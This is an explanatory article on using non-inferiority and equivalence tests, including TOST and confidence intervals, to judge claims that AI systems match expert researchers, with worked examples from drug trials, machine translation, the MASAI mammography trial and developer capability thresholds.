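# Non-inferiority and equivalence testing for claims that AI matches expert researchers

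## What it means to say that an AI matches expert researchers

Non-inferiority and equivalence tests are statistical tests of whether one thing is about as good as another. They come from clinical trials, where a company may want to show that a new drug works no worse than an existing one, or that a generic copy has the same effect as the original. Unlike an ordinary significance test, which can give evidence that two groups differ, these tests can give evidence that any difference is too small to matter. Researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

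Claims that an AI system does machine learning or AI safety research as well as human experts usually rest on a comparison of scores from a limited number of tasks and people. The scores are hardly ever equal, and the AI comes out a little behind or a little ahead. Whether the AI matches the experts depends on how large a shortfall one is willing to overlook and how precisely the study measured the difference.

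### A typical comparison

Comparing an AI with expert researchers starts with a set of research tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6, lists AI research tasks such as working on kernels (the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips), forecasting a time series, training a language model, building a compiler, and using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for a four-legged robot.

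Each task needs a scoring rule. The obvious score for a kernel is the speed of the finished program, and for a forecast it is the error on data the forecaster has not seen. An open-ended task, such as proposing an experiment, needs a judge with a marking scheme. Because these scores have different units, researchers convert them to a common scale, such as 0 to 100, before averaging them. Many tasks also come with starter code, a working but unimpressive program that every participant receives and tries to improve.

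The AI then attempts the tasks as an agent: it writes and executes code over many steps without a person guiding it. Each complete attempt at a task is called a run. Agents do not get the same result every time, so researchers make several runs per task. Anthropic, for example, sampled each version of Opus 4.6 several times on its agentic tests. The researchers also pay a few experts to attempt the same tasks, ideally with the same instructions, tools and time limit. The experts' scores are the human baseline.

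Collecting the human baseline costs more than running the AI. If a task takes a skilled engineer a working day, each further human attempt costs a day's pay, while each further AI run costs only computing time. Baselining also requires research of its own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, devotes an appendix to baselining and estimating task difficulty. Studies therefore tend to have many AI runs and few human participants.

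### Three claims about the gap

The central quantity is the gap, D, which is the mean AI score minus the mean human score. If the AI averages 57 points and the experts average 60, the measured gap is −3. A negative gap means the AI did worse.

The gap measured in a study depends on the particular tasks, runs and people in that study. The true gap is the value that the measured gap would approach if the researchers kept adding tasks, runs and experts of the same kind indefinitely. People who call an AI as good as an expert are making a claim about the true gap, which nobody observes.

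To say what "as good as" means, one more number is necessary. The margin, δ, is the largest shortfall that would still count as matching the experts, and the researchers have to fix it before they see the data. (How to choose it is a hard problem, and a large part of the medical literature is about nothing else.) With D and δ in hand, "the AI matches the experts" separates into three different claims:

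- Superiority: the AI is better, so D > 0.
- Non-inferiority: the AI is not worse by as much as the margin, so D > −δ.
- Equivalence: the AI and the experts are the same to within the margin, so −δ < D < δ.

Most people who say that an AI matches experts seem to mean non-inferiority, since they would be unlikely to withdraw the claim if the AI turned out to be far better. Equivalence is the right claim when exceeding the standard would do as much harm as falling short of it. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) gives two examples from medicine: generic drugs, which should do what the original does and no more, and successive lots of a vaccine. A research comparison would need equivalence if, for example, somebody wanted to use AI runs in place of human attempts to find out how hard a task is for people, because an AI that was much better than people would make every task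 look too easy.

A superior AI is automatically non-inferior, but a non-inferior AI can still be worse than the experts. If the margin is 5 points and the AI's true score is 3 points below the experts', the AI is both worse than the experts and non-inferior to them. Schumi and Wittes point out that a large enough trial can establish both facts from the same data. Reports that AI now matches researchers and that researchers are still ahead could then both be right.

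### What a sample can show

An invented example will serve for the statistical terms. A study has 25 tasks, scored from 0 to 100, and a margin of 5 points. The AI averages 57 and the experts 60, so the measured gap is −3. The difference between them varies a good deal from task to task: on some tasks the AI leads by 20 points, on others it trails by 30. Say that the standard deviation of these differences is 20 points. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far a measured gap typically lies from the true one, is then 20/√25 = 4 points. (The example treats variation between tasks as the only source of error. Real studies also have to reckon with variation between runs and between experts.)

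A null hypothesis is the statement that a test tries to reject. In an ordinary test for a difference, it is that there is no difference, or D = 0. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as the actual data, if the null hypothesis were true. Here it is about 0.46, so if the AI and the experts were exactly level, studies of this size would measure a gap of 3 points or more, in either direction, nearly half the time. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so this study gives no reason to reject it. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

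A non-inferiority test has a different null hypothesis, that the AI falls short by the margin or more (D ≤ −δ). Schumi and Wittes remark that this looks backwards, since a "null" hypothesis now asserts a substantial difference. But a test can only reject its null hypothesis, so anyone who wants evidence that the AI is close to the experts has to make "the AI is not close" the null hypothesis.

A confidence interval presents the same information in a more readable form. It is a range around the measured gap, computed so that if researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true gap. The interval extends about two standard errors to either side, which in the example gives a range from about −11 to +5.

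That range is too wide to support any of the three claims, so the study is inconclusive. The range includes zero, so the study has not shown that the AI is better or worse. It also extends well below −5, which means the study has not ruled out a shortfall larger than the margin, as both non-inferiority and equivalence require.

A false positive is a false conclusion that the data seem to support. In a test for a difference, this means finding a difference where none exists. In a non-inferiority test, it means concluding that the AI matches the experts when its true shortfall is at least as large as the margin. Researchers choose the false positive rate they will tolerate, commonly 5% or 2.5%, and design the test not to exceed it.

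The other possible error is failing to reach a true conclusion, and a test's power is its probability of avoiding that error. Suppose the AI in the example matches the experts, so that the true gap is zero. With 25 tasks and a tolerated false positive rate of 2.5%, a non-inferiority test would conclude that the AI is non-inferior a little under one time in four. With 100 tasks, the standard error halves to 2 points and the power rises to about 70%. A small study will therefore usually fail to show that an AI matches the experts, even when it does.

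### The model of the drug trial

The most direct way to find out whether a drug works is to give some patients the drug and others a placebo. Once an effective treatment exists, this may be unethical, because the patients on placebo would go without it. Researchers instead compare the new drug with the existing one, which is then called the active control. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* (Kummervold, Johnsen and colleagues, 2012) gives this ethical problem and cost as the two reasons why non-inferiority and equivalence trials have become popular.

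The new drug can be worth having even if it does no better in that comparison. Schumi and Wittes mention treatments that have fewer side effects, improve quality of life or are easier to take. To prevent tuberculosis, for example, doctors might give up a small amount of benefit for a simpler dosing schedule. The same reasoning applies to telemedicine, where a video consultation that saves the patient a long journey can be worthwhile if it is no worse than a visit to the clinic. Kummervold and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of telemedicine and online health services that were presented as non-inferiority studies.

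AI systems fit this pattern well. A laboratory that can have an experiment done overnight for a fraction of an engineer's pay may accept a slightly worse result. The parts of a drug trial correspond to the parts of a research comparison roughly as follows.

| Drug trial | Research comparison |
|---|---|
| New drug | AI system |
| Existing drug (active control) | Human experts |
| Placebo | A novice, or the unmodified starter code |
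| Patients | Research tasks |
| Health outcome | Score on a task |
| Fewer side effects, easier dosing, lower price | Lower cost, faster work |

The placebo row is easy to forget, because an AI can be compared with experts without it. Schumi and Wittes describe why the US Food and Drug Administration worries about trials without a placebo group. If the new drug and the old one perform alike, perhaps neither would have beaten a placebo. The same problem can arise in the example above, where the AI scored 57 and the experts 60. If the unmodified starter code scores 56, then neither the AI nor the experts achieved much on these tasks, and their similar scores are not evidence that the AI has an expert's skill.

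The analogy with drug trials is imperfect. The ethical argument against giving patients a placebo doesn't apply here, since it harms nobody to let a novice try a machine learning task or to run the starter code unchanged. Studies leave out these baselines because of budget or oversight. An existing drug is also the same compound for every patient, while "expert researcher" can mean a doctoral student with four hours to spare or a senior engineer with a week. A patient in a drug trial usually receives only one of the two treatments, but the AI and the experts can attempt the same task. Researchers can therefore compare them task by task, as in the example.

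### Who makes the claim

Research papers claim parity when they print a human baseline next to a model's scores, and news reports claim it more freely. HLTH (2026), a health industry outlet, reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had matched or exceeded experienced scientists on selected protein design tasks. "Matched or exceeded" sounds like a claim of non-inferiority, but it can be tested only if a margin is specified. Other parity claims are not based on scores. For example, the TechRadar headline *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* conveys somebody's impression of working with Anthropic's later models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

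The claims with the most at stake concern developers' safety policies, which list capabilities that would call for stronger precautions. Some of these capability thresholds are set at the level of a human expert. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, has such a threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of 5, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and the automation of research is a plausible cause. An earlier version, from March 2025, set a threshold at a more junior level, which Anthropic (2026) summarises in its history of the policy as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work.

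Only the wording about substitution compares an AI with experts. The doubling criterion is about the speed of progress, and a company can meet it while its models still fall short of its staff. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met under the doubling criterion, based on the progress it expects. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

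The phrase "fully substitute" does not completely specify D and δ. The policy sets a numerical tolerance for cost but not for quality, so a reader cannot tell how much worse than the staff a model could be and still count as a substitute. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

Under a safety threshold, a developer that wants to release its model without the stronger precautions has to show that the model is not as good as an expert, the opposite of what a company advertising its model wants to show. For example, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers", and judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. To support such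 a statement statistically, the developer would need the reverse of a non-inferiority test, one that tries to show that the AI is worse than the experts by more than δ.

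## Why finding no significant difference does not show parity

A claim of non-inferiority requires a margin, δ, and evidence that the true gap lies above −δ. Many claims of parity rest instead on a result that is easier to get, a p-value above 0.05 in an ordinary test for a difference. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) def 
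ines human parity this way, as "no statistically significant difference" between people's quality scores for a machine's translations and their scores for human ones. The Microsoft team's best system met that condition against professional translators, so the team announced human parity.

Defining parity as the absence of a significant difference reverses the burden of proof. Equality is the null hypothesis of a difference test, so it stands unless the data give a reason to reject it. A large p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising if the AI and the experts were equal. The same data might be just as unsurprising if the AI were much worse, a possibility the test does not examine.

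Fewer attempts and more variable scores both raise the standard error, so a small or noisy study tends to produce a large p-value whether or not the AI matches the experts. Kummervold and colleagues point out that a study with fewer participants is more likely to give a non-significant result, even though removing people doesn't make the two groups more equal. Taken literally, the Microsoft definition would let a mediocre translation system reach human parity if few enough people rated it.

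Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. The word implies that the treatments are the same, when usually the trial has only failed to find evidence that they differ. Their example is a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and sclerotherapy, an injection that closes the veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. This gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real, which is about the chance that a test at the usual 5% level has when the treatments are identical. They concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

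Many trials were too small. Altman and Bland cite a sample of 71 trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978–79 that found no significant difference. Only 30% of them were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness. Small trials can also miss a real benefit. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five found a significant effect, yet all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated the treatment.

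### Ten runs against ten attempts

Suppose researchers score attempts at a research task from 0 to 1 and have set a margin of 0.15. Ten AI runs average 0.50 and ten expert attempts average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group. The gap of −0.10 has a standard error of 0.25 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.11, so it is 0.89 standard errors from zero and the p-value is about 0.38. The difference is not statistically significant, so the AI has reached parity by the Microsoft definition.

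The same numbers are compatible with the AI being much worse than the experts. A one-sided 95% lower bound is calculated so that the true gap would lie above it in 95% of repeated studies. Here it is 1.73 standard errors below the measured gap, at about −0.29. If the experts' true average is 0.60, the study cannot exclude an AI average of 0.31, which is about half as high and a shortfall of nearly twice the margin.

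This design would also often miss a shortfall that matters. If the AI is truly 0.15 worse than the experts, which is too much to count as matching them by the team's own standard, a comparison of ten runs with ten attempts will still show no significant difference about three times in four. The team could then announce that result as parity. The same AI would pass a non-inferiority test at the 5% level only one time in twenty.

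The following table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, with the standard deviation still at 0.25.

| Attempts per side | Smallest measured gap that is significant | Chance of no significant difference if the AI is truly 0.15 worse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 75% |
| 40 | 0.11 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1% |
| 400 | 0.03 | practically zero |

Conversely, a significant difference in a very large study does not rule out parity. With 400 attempts per side, a measured gap of −0.04 is significant (p is about 0.02), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.075 to −0.005. The AI is worse, but its shortfall is well within 0.15, so it matches the experts by the standard fixed in advance.

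Nobody is likely to pay for 400 expert attempts at a day-long task, but studies that involve only AI models easily reach such numbers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials. With that many, even an effect far too small to matter would be statistically significant. The study therefore uses an equivalence test and reports the smallest margin its data support instead of choosing one.

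### The mistake in practice

The telemedicine review by Kummervold and colleagues included 16 self-described non-inferiority studies. Seven of them tested only for a difference and claimed non-inferiority when they didn't find a significant one. Four of those seven set no margin, and the other three stated some kind of margin but did not test against it. The remaining nine studies ran a non-inferiority test, and eight passed. In the one that failed, an ordinary difference test would have shown the telemedicine group doing significantly worse.

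An older and broader sample looks worse. *Claims of equivalence in medical research* (Greene et al., 2000) examined 88 medical papers from 1992 to 1996 whose main claim was equivalence. In 67% of them, the claim followed a failed attempt to show that one treatment was better. Only 23% set a boundary for equivalence and confirmed it with a suitable test, and the remaining 10% offered no statistical support. A quarter of the papers had 20 or fewer patients per group.

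The problem persists in prominent journals. *Some superiority trials with nonsignificant results published in high impact factor journals* (Rajendrabose, Collet and colleagues, 2025) examined 147 trials from 2021 that had tried and failed to show that one active treatment was better than another. In 19 of them, the new treatment was safer, cheaper or more convenient, so a non-inferiority trial would have made sense. Eleven of the 19 trial reports recommended the new treatment anyway, five of them because the two treatments had seemed to work comparably well. The 19 trials also tended to be smaller, with a median of 120 patients against 260 in the rest.

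Psychologists also often treat a non-significant finding as showing no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles and estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discuss such a finding make this mistake. They coded strictly, counting milder wording such as "the groups were similar" as a misreading. But only 4% to 8% of articles explicitly raised the possibility that an effect existed and the study had failed to find it. Murphy and colleagues found no significant change between 2009 and 2021, though a change may have gone undetected.

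Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) re-examined the Microsoft machine translation data in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. They asked professional translators which of two translations, one human and one by the Microsoft system, better conveyed the original. With isolated sentences, the translators chose the machine's version 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.244). With whole news articles, they preferred the human version by 52% to 37%, a significant difference. Both comparisons had about 200 judgments, so sample size does not explain the change. Some translation errors are visible only in context, so raters who see single sentences cannot penalise them.

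The choice of raters also affected the result. In another experiment by Läubli and colleagues, two professional translators rated the human translations significantly higher than the Microsoft system's. Three language-technology researchers did not, even with 2,088 ratings between them, and they agreed with one another less than the professionals did. If parity is defined as a non-significant result, it is easier to reach when the raters are less discerning.

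*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) notes that evaluations of human parity are designed to find ties, so low statistical power can produce the result the evaluators are looking for. A claim of parity may then be just a Type II error, which is a failure to detect a difference that exists. The paper includes a power analysis to suggest how many translations such a study needs.

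In *The Organization of Inference*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) treated an ambiguous result more carefully. They compared two ways of organising an AI agent's work, with no humans involved, but the statistical question is the same. The agent had to fix reported problems in open-source software, on 40 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It either started work at once or first wrote a plan, which used up part of a total allowance of 12,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Two models each made three runs per task under each arrangement. The models succeeded in 55.4% of runs without a plan and 45.6% with one.

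The gap was therefore about −10 percentage points. It was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10), but this did not show that planning makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues also ran TOST (two one-sided tests, the standard procedure for equivalence), using the 10-point margin fixed in their protocol. Its p-value was 0.500 or 0.471, depending on whether the one missing result counts as a failure or a success. These values are close to one half because the measured gap lay almost exactly on the margin. If the true gap were −10 points, about half of all such studies would measure a smaller shortfall. The 95% confidence interval ran from −20.4 to 0.0 points, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that a substantial penalty for planning remained possible.

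They could hardly have shown equivalence in any case. Their p-values imply a standard error of a little under 6 points. To pass TOST at the 5% level, a measured gap has to lie about 1.7 standard errors, or nearly 10 points here, inside both ends of the margin, so only a gap of almost exactly zero would have passed. Forty tasks were enough to reveal a large difference, however. With a 24,000-token allowance, planning was 29.6 points ahead (interval 20.8 to 38.8).

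### The reply that the study had enough power

A defender of the difference test can argue that these problems apply only to studies with low power, and that a non-significant result from a high-powered study is good evidence of parity. Whether that is right depends on how the power is calculated.

Some researchers calculate power after the study, by assuming that the true gap equals the measured one and working out how often a study of that size would find it significant. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call this "observed power" and show that it adds nothing, because the p-value completely determines it. In a standard test, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and a larger p-value always corresponds to a lower power. In the ten-against-ten example it is about 14%. A clearly non-significant result therefore always has low observed power, which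 only repeats that the result was not significant. Yet the practice is popular. Hoenig and Heisey found articles advocating power calculations after the experiment in 19 applied journals, two of which asked authors for them.

It makes more sense to calculate power before collecting any data, and for a gap that would matter, such as the margin. This is a good way to plan a study, but it can still mislead once the results are in. With 45 attempts per side and the same standard deviation of 0.25, a study has 80% power, a common target, to detect a shortfall equal to the margin of 0.15. Suppose that it again measures a gap of −0.10. The p-value is now about 0.06, so the result is non-significant even though the study had respectable power. Yet the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to just above zero, with −0.15 well inside it. The measured gap is closer to −0.15 than to zero, so the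 data fit a shortfall as large as the margin better than they fit equality.

The calculation goes wrong because the planned power does not depend on the study's results. It is the same whether the measured gap is zero or just short of significance. Hoenig and Heisey give a more extreme case, in which a study had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of a certain size, found no significant effect, and still could not rule out an effect of that size.

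Requiring high power and a non-significant result also penalizes precise studies. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the largest gap that can pass as "no significant difference" shrinks from 0.23 with ten attempts per side to 0.03 with 400. More precise measurement therefore makes it harder to conclude that a slightly worse AI matches the experts, even if the gap is well within the margin. Hoenig and Heisey credit the statistician Schuirmann with observing that a reasonable equivalence test should do essentially the opposite.

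The defender is right that a non-significant difference in a very large study can rule out a large shortfall. With 400 attempts per side, a non-significant gap must be smaller than about 0.035, and the 95% interval then cannot extend beyond about 0.07 in either direction, which rules out a shortfall of 0.15. But this conclusion comes from the interval, which would also rule out that shortfall if the gap were −0.04 and the difference significant.

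The confidence interval already reflects the number of attempts, the spread of the scores and the measured gap, so a separate power figure adds no information once the data are in. If the interval extends below −δ, the study has not shown parity, however large the p-value for a difference. Small or noisy studies usually give an inconclusive result, which the University of Oxford called "the honest answer" when it announced a 2026 paper in *PNAS* that recommends equivalence testing.

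## How non-inferiority and equivalence tests work

An ordinary significance test measures how far a result lies from zero. Non-inferiority and equivalence tests use almost the same arithmetic but measure the distance from the margin, δ.

### Testing for non-inferiority

The null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test (H0) is that D ≤ −δ, and the alternative hypothesis (H1) is that D > −δ.

The test statistic is

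t = (measured gap + δ) / SE

where SE is the standard error of the gap. It counts how many standard errors the measured gap lies above −δ. With δ set to zero, it becomes the statistic of an ordinary test for a difference.

Researchers reject H0 if t exceeds a critical value. In large samples, this value is 1.645 for a 5% false positive rate and 1.96 for 2.5%. It is somewhat higher in small samples because the standard error is a rougher estimate. H0 covers every gap of −δ or lower, but it is enough to test against −δ. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that the false positive rate equals the chosen level when the true gap is exactly −δ, and is lower when the true gap is below −δ.

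In the earlier example with 25 tasks, the measured gap was −3, the standard error 4 and the margin 5. The statistic is (−3 + 5)/4 = 0.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.31. If the AI were truly 5 points worse, nearly a third of such studies would measure a gap at least this favourable to it, so the test does not reject H0. With 400 tasks and the same measured gap, the standard error would be 1, the statistic 2 and the p-value about 0.02, so the AI would pass.

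The right standard error depends on the design. If the AI and the experts attempt the same tasks, it comes from the spread of the task-by-task differences, as in this example. If the two sets of attempts are separate, it comes from the spread within each group:

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attempts. This version is called Welch's test. The older Student's test assumes that both groups vary equally and pools their standard deviations. Lakens recommends Welch's test whenever the groups differ in size, and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends it as the default.

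The choice between Welch's test and Student's matters a great deal when there are many AI runs and few experts. Suppose 100 AI runs have a standard deviation of 0.10 and ten expert attempts have a standard deviation of 0.30. Welch's formula gives a standard error of 0.095. Student's gives 0.043, because its pooled standard deviation comes mostly from the AI runs and greatly understates how much the experts vary. With a measured gap of −0.05 and a margin of 0.15, the AI would easily pass Student's test (t = 2.3) but fail Welch's (t = 1.0).

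### Two one-sided tests

The null hypothesis for equivalence has two parts: the AI is worse by δ or more, or it is better by δ or more. TOST deals with them separately. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits it to the statisticians Schuirmann, who published it in 1987, and Westlake. It has three steps:

1. Test against the lower margin with (measured gap + δ)/SE, and reject D ≤ −δ if the result is above the critical value. This step is the non-inferiority test.
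2. Test against the upper margin with (measured gap − δ)/SE, and reject D ≥ δ if the result is below minus the critical value.
3. Conclude that the two are equivalent only if both tests reject. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value for equivalence.

Lakens gives an example from psychology, where an experiment with 21 people per group had found that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgments. In a replication, 95 people in the control group averaged 5.25 on a 7-point scale and 89 people exposed to organic food averaged 5.22. The difference of 0.03 had a standard error of about 0.13. Lakens uses a margin of 0.384 points, derived from the effect size the original experiment could have detected. The two test statistics are then about 3.1 and −2.7, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. Both tests reject, so the replication rules out an effect of 0.384 points or more in either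 direction, though no sample could show that the effect is exactly zero.

Running two tests normally calls for a correction, because each test adds a chance of a false positive. TOST needs no correction because both tests have to succeed. If the AI and the experts are not equivalent, the true gap lies beyond exactly one of the two margins. TOST can then wrongly conclude equivalence only if the test against that margin gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time.

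TOST can be too conservative. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations* notes that more powerful equivalence tests exist, though Lakens thinks their small advantage does not justify the added complexity. A noisy study may have no chance of passing TOST. With a standard error of 4 points and margins of 5, even a measured gap of zero would fail. That study could still show non-inferiority, which involves only the lower margin, if the AI scored at least about 2 points higher than the experts.

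### The same tests as confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows the result of both tests. At the 5% level, the lower test rejects when the measured gap minus 1.645 standard errors is above −δ, and the upper test rejects when the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors is below δ. Those two limits are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, which leaves out 5% on each side. TOST at the 5% level therefore establishes equivalence exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. Tomek and colleagues stress that the interval and the p-values express the same decision, so researchers can't pick whichever favors their hypothesis.

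Drug regulators usually set a stricter standard for non-inferiority. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks for a two-sided 95% interval, or equivalently a one-sided 97.5% interval, that lies entirely on the favourable side of the margin. This corresponds to a false positive rate of 2.5%, which keeps non-inferiority trials in line with ordinary ones. A conventional two-sided test at 5% has a 2.5% chance of finding a useless drug better than its comparator and a 2.5% chance of finding it worse, and only the first error would put it on the market.

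Bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug delivers the same dose to the body as the original, follow another convention. According to Tomek and colleagues, the 90% interval for the ratio of the generic to the original must fall within 0.80 to 1.25. The limits are symmetrical in proportional terms, since 1.25 is 1/0.80. EMA's draft of a newer guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence does not cover these studies.

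The two conventions can lead to different conclusions from the same data. If an AI trails the experts by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 2 and a margin of 5, the test statistic is 1.75. The AI is non-inferior at the 5% level but not at the 2.5% level. Equivalently, the lower end of the 90% interval is −4.8, just inside the margin, while the lower end of the 95% interval is −5.4, outside it. A reader who sees only the word "non-inferior" can't tell which standard the AI met.

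### Every position of the interval

Schumi and Wittes distinguish five outcomes of a non-inferiority trial, according to where the confidence interval lies relative to −δ and zero. Adding the upper margin, +δ, raises the number of possible outcomes to ten. The table uses a margin of 5 points and a 95% interval throughout, which makes the test of equivalence stricter than the usual 90% interval would.

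| 95% interval for the gap | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −12 to −7 | Wholly below −δ | Worse by more than the margin |
| −9 to −2 | Includes −δ, below zero | Worse; unclear whether non-inferior |
| −8 to 3 | Includes −δ and zero | Inconclusive |
| −9 to 8 | Includes −δ, zero and δ | Inconclusive |
| −4 to −1 | Between −δ and zero | Worse, but non-inferior and equivalent |
| −4 to 3 | Includes zero, within both margins | Non-inferior and equivalent; no clear difference |
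| −3 to 8 | Includes zero and δ | Non-inferior; unclear whether better or equivalent |
| 1 to 4 | Between zero and δ | Better, but equivalent |
| 2 to 9 | Above zero, includes δ | Better; unclear whether equivalent |
| 7 to 12 | Wholly above δ | Better by more than the margin |

When an AI is "worse, but non-inferior", a fair summary would be that it does slightly worse than the experts, but by less than the amount that matters. The phrase sounds like a contradiction because the everyday opposite of "non-inferior" is "inferior", but Schumi and Wittes point out that in statistics the opposite is "not non-inferior".

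For the same reason, failing a non-inferiority test does not show that the AI is worse than the experts. In the two inconclusive rows, the AI might be level with them, a little better or much worse. Tomek and colleagues illustrate this with two groups' heart rates, where a difference of up to 3 beats per minute is too small to matter. When the groups are small, neither the difference (p = 0.28) nor the equivalence test is significant. With many more measurements, the difference is still not significant, but both one-sided tests are, so the groups are equivalent.

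### A worked case: the MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a large medical trial, shows how these verdicts work in practice and how easily people misreport them. It compared two ways of reading breast X-rays in Sweden's national screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

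The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, and the analysis covered all but 19. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, an AI system first scored the images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read images scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

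The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. A lower rate is better, so the signs are reversed and the danger is a rate that is too high. The researchers set the margin at 20% on the ratio scale, so the whole 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates had to lie below 1.20 to show non-inferiority.

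There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below the margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. The published figures are enough to reconstruct the test statistic. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, and the width of the interval then implies a standard error of about 0.152. The result is therefore (log 1.20 − log 0.88)/0.152, or about 2.0, standard errors below the margin. This gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, which is below the regulators' threshold of 0.025.

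Gommers and colleagues report a p-value of 0.41 from the ordinary test for a difference. It is large because the confidence interval includes 1. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase, including no change. The best single estimate is a 12% reduction, but the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

Many readers will have concluded that it did. AusDoc's headline presents the reduction as fact, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, wrote of "significant decreases" in the rate. Farrant (2026), in *AI may help detect aggressive breast cancers earlier, researchers say*, describes the difference as 11 fewer cancers, which shows how small the numbers were, but doesn't mention that the difference could be due to chance. A later expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*,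 correctly calls the reduction non-significant.

Other results from the trial were clearer. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% in the control group, a significant difference (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. The 95% confidence interval in each group ran only from 98.4% to 98.6%, so any true difference must be very small. The p-value of 0.88 alone would not have shown this.

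MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not. Farrant reports that radiologists still made the final decision about whether to recall a woman for further tests. A similar study in research would compare scientists with and without an AI assistant, and it would not show that the AI alone matches the scientists. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 0.93 to 1.04), which was also non-inferior.

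Results for a person with AI and for AI alone can differ widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which doctors worked through diagnostic cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Moving from non-inferiority to superiority

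After showing that AI support was non-inferior, the MASAI researchers could also test for superiority without using a stricter threshold to account for the second test. They could not claim superiority for interval cancers because the confidence interval included 1. If its upper limit had been 0.95, they could have claimed both non-inferiority and superiority.

The second test does not raise the overall risk of a false positive, because an AI that is better than the experts must also be non-inferior to them. Suppose each test has a false positive rate of 2.5%, and superiority is tested only if the first test shows non-inferiority. If the AI truly falls short by the margin or more, both claims are false, but either claim can be made only if the first test gives a false positive, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If the AI is level with the experts or falls short by less than the margin,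 only the superiority claim can be wrong, and the risk is again at most 2.5%. Statisticians call this procedure closed testing.

Researchers may also test for non-inferiority after a superiority test fails, but Schumi and Wittes allow this only if the margin was fixed in advance. Otherwise, a team that hoped to show that its AI beats experts, and got an interval from −4.2 to 3, could decide afterwards that 5 points is a reasonable margin. The team could make any disappointing result pass by choosing a margin just beyond the lower end of the interval.

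The exemption from a penalty covers two claims about the same outcome, but not a search through many outcomes for one on which the AI outperforms the experts. If a study tests superiority separately on 20 kinds of research task, each at the 2.5% significance level, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive when the AI performs exactly as well as the experts on all of them and the results are independent.

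### The Bayesian version

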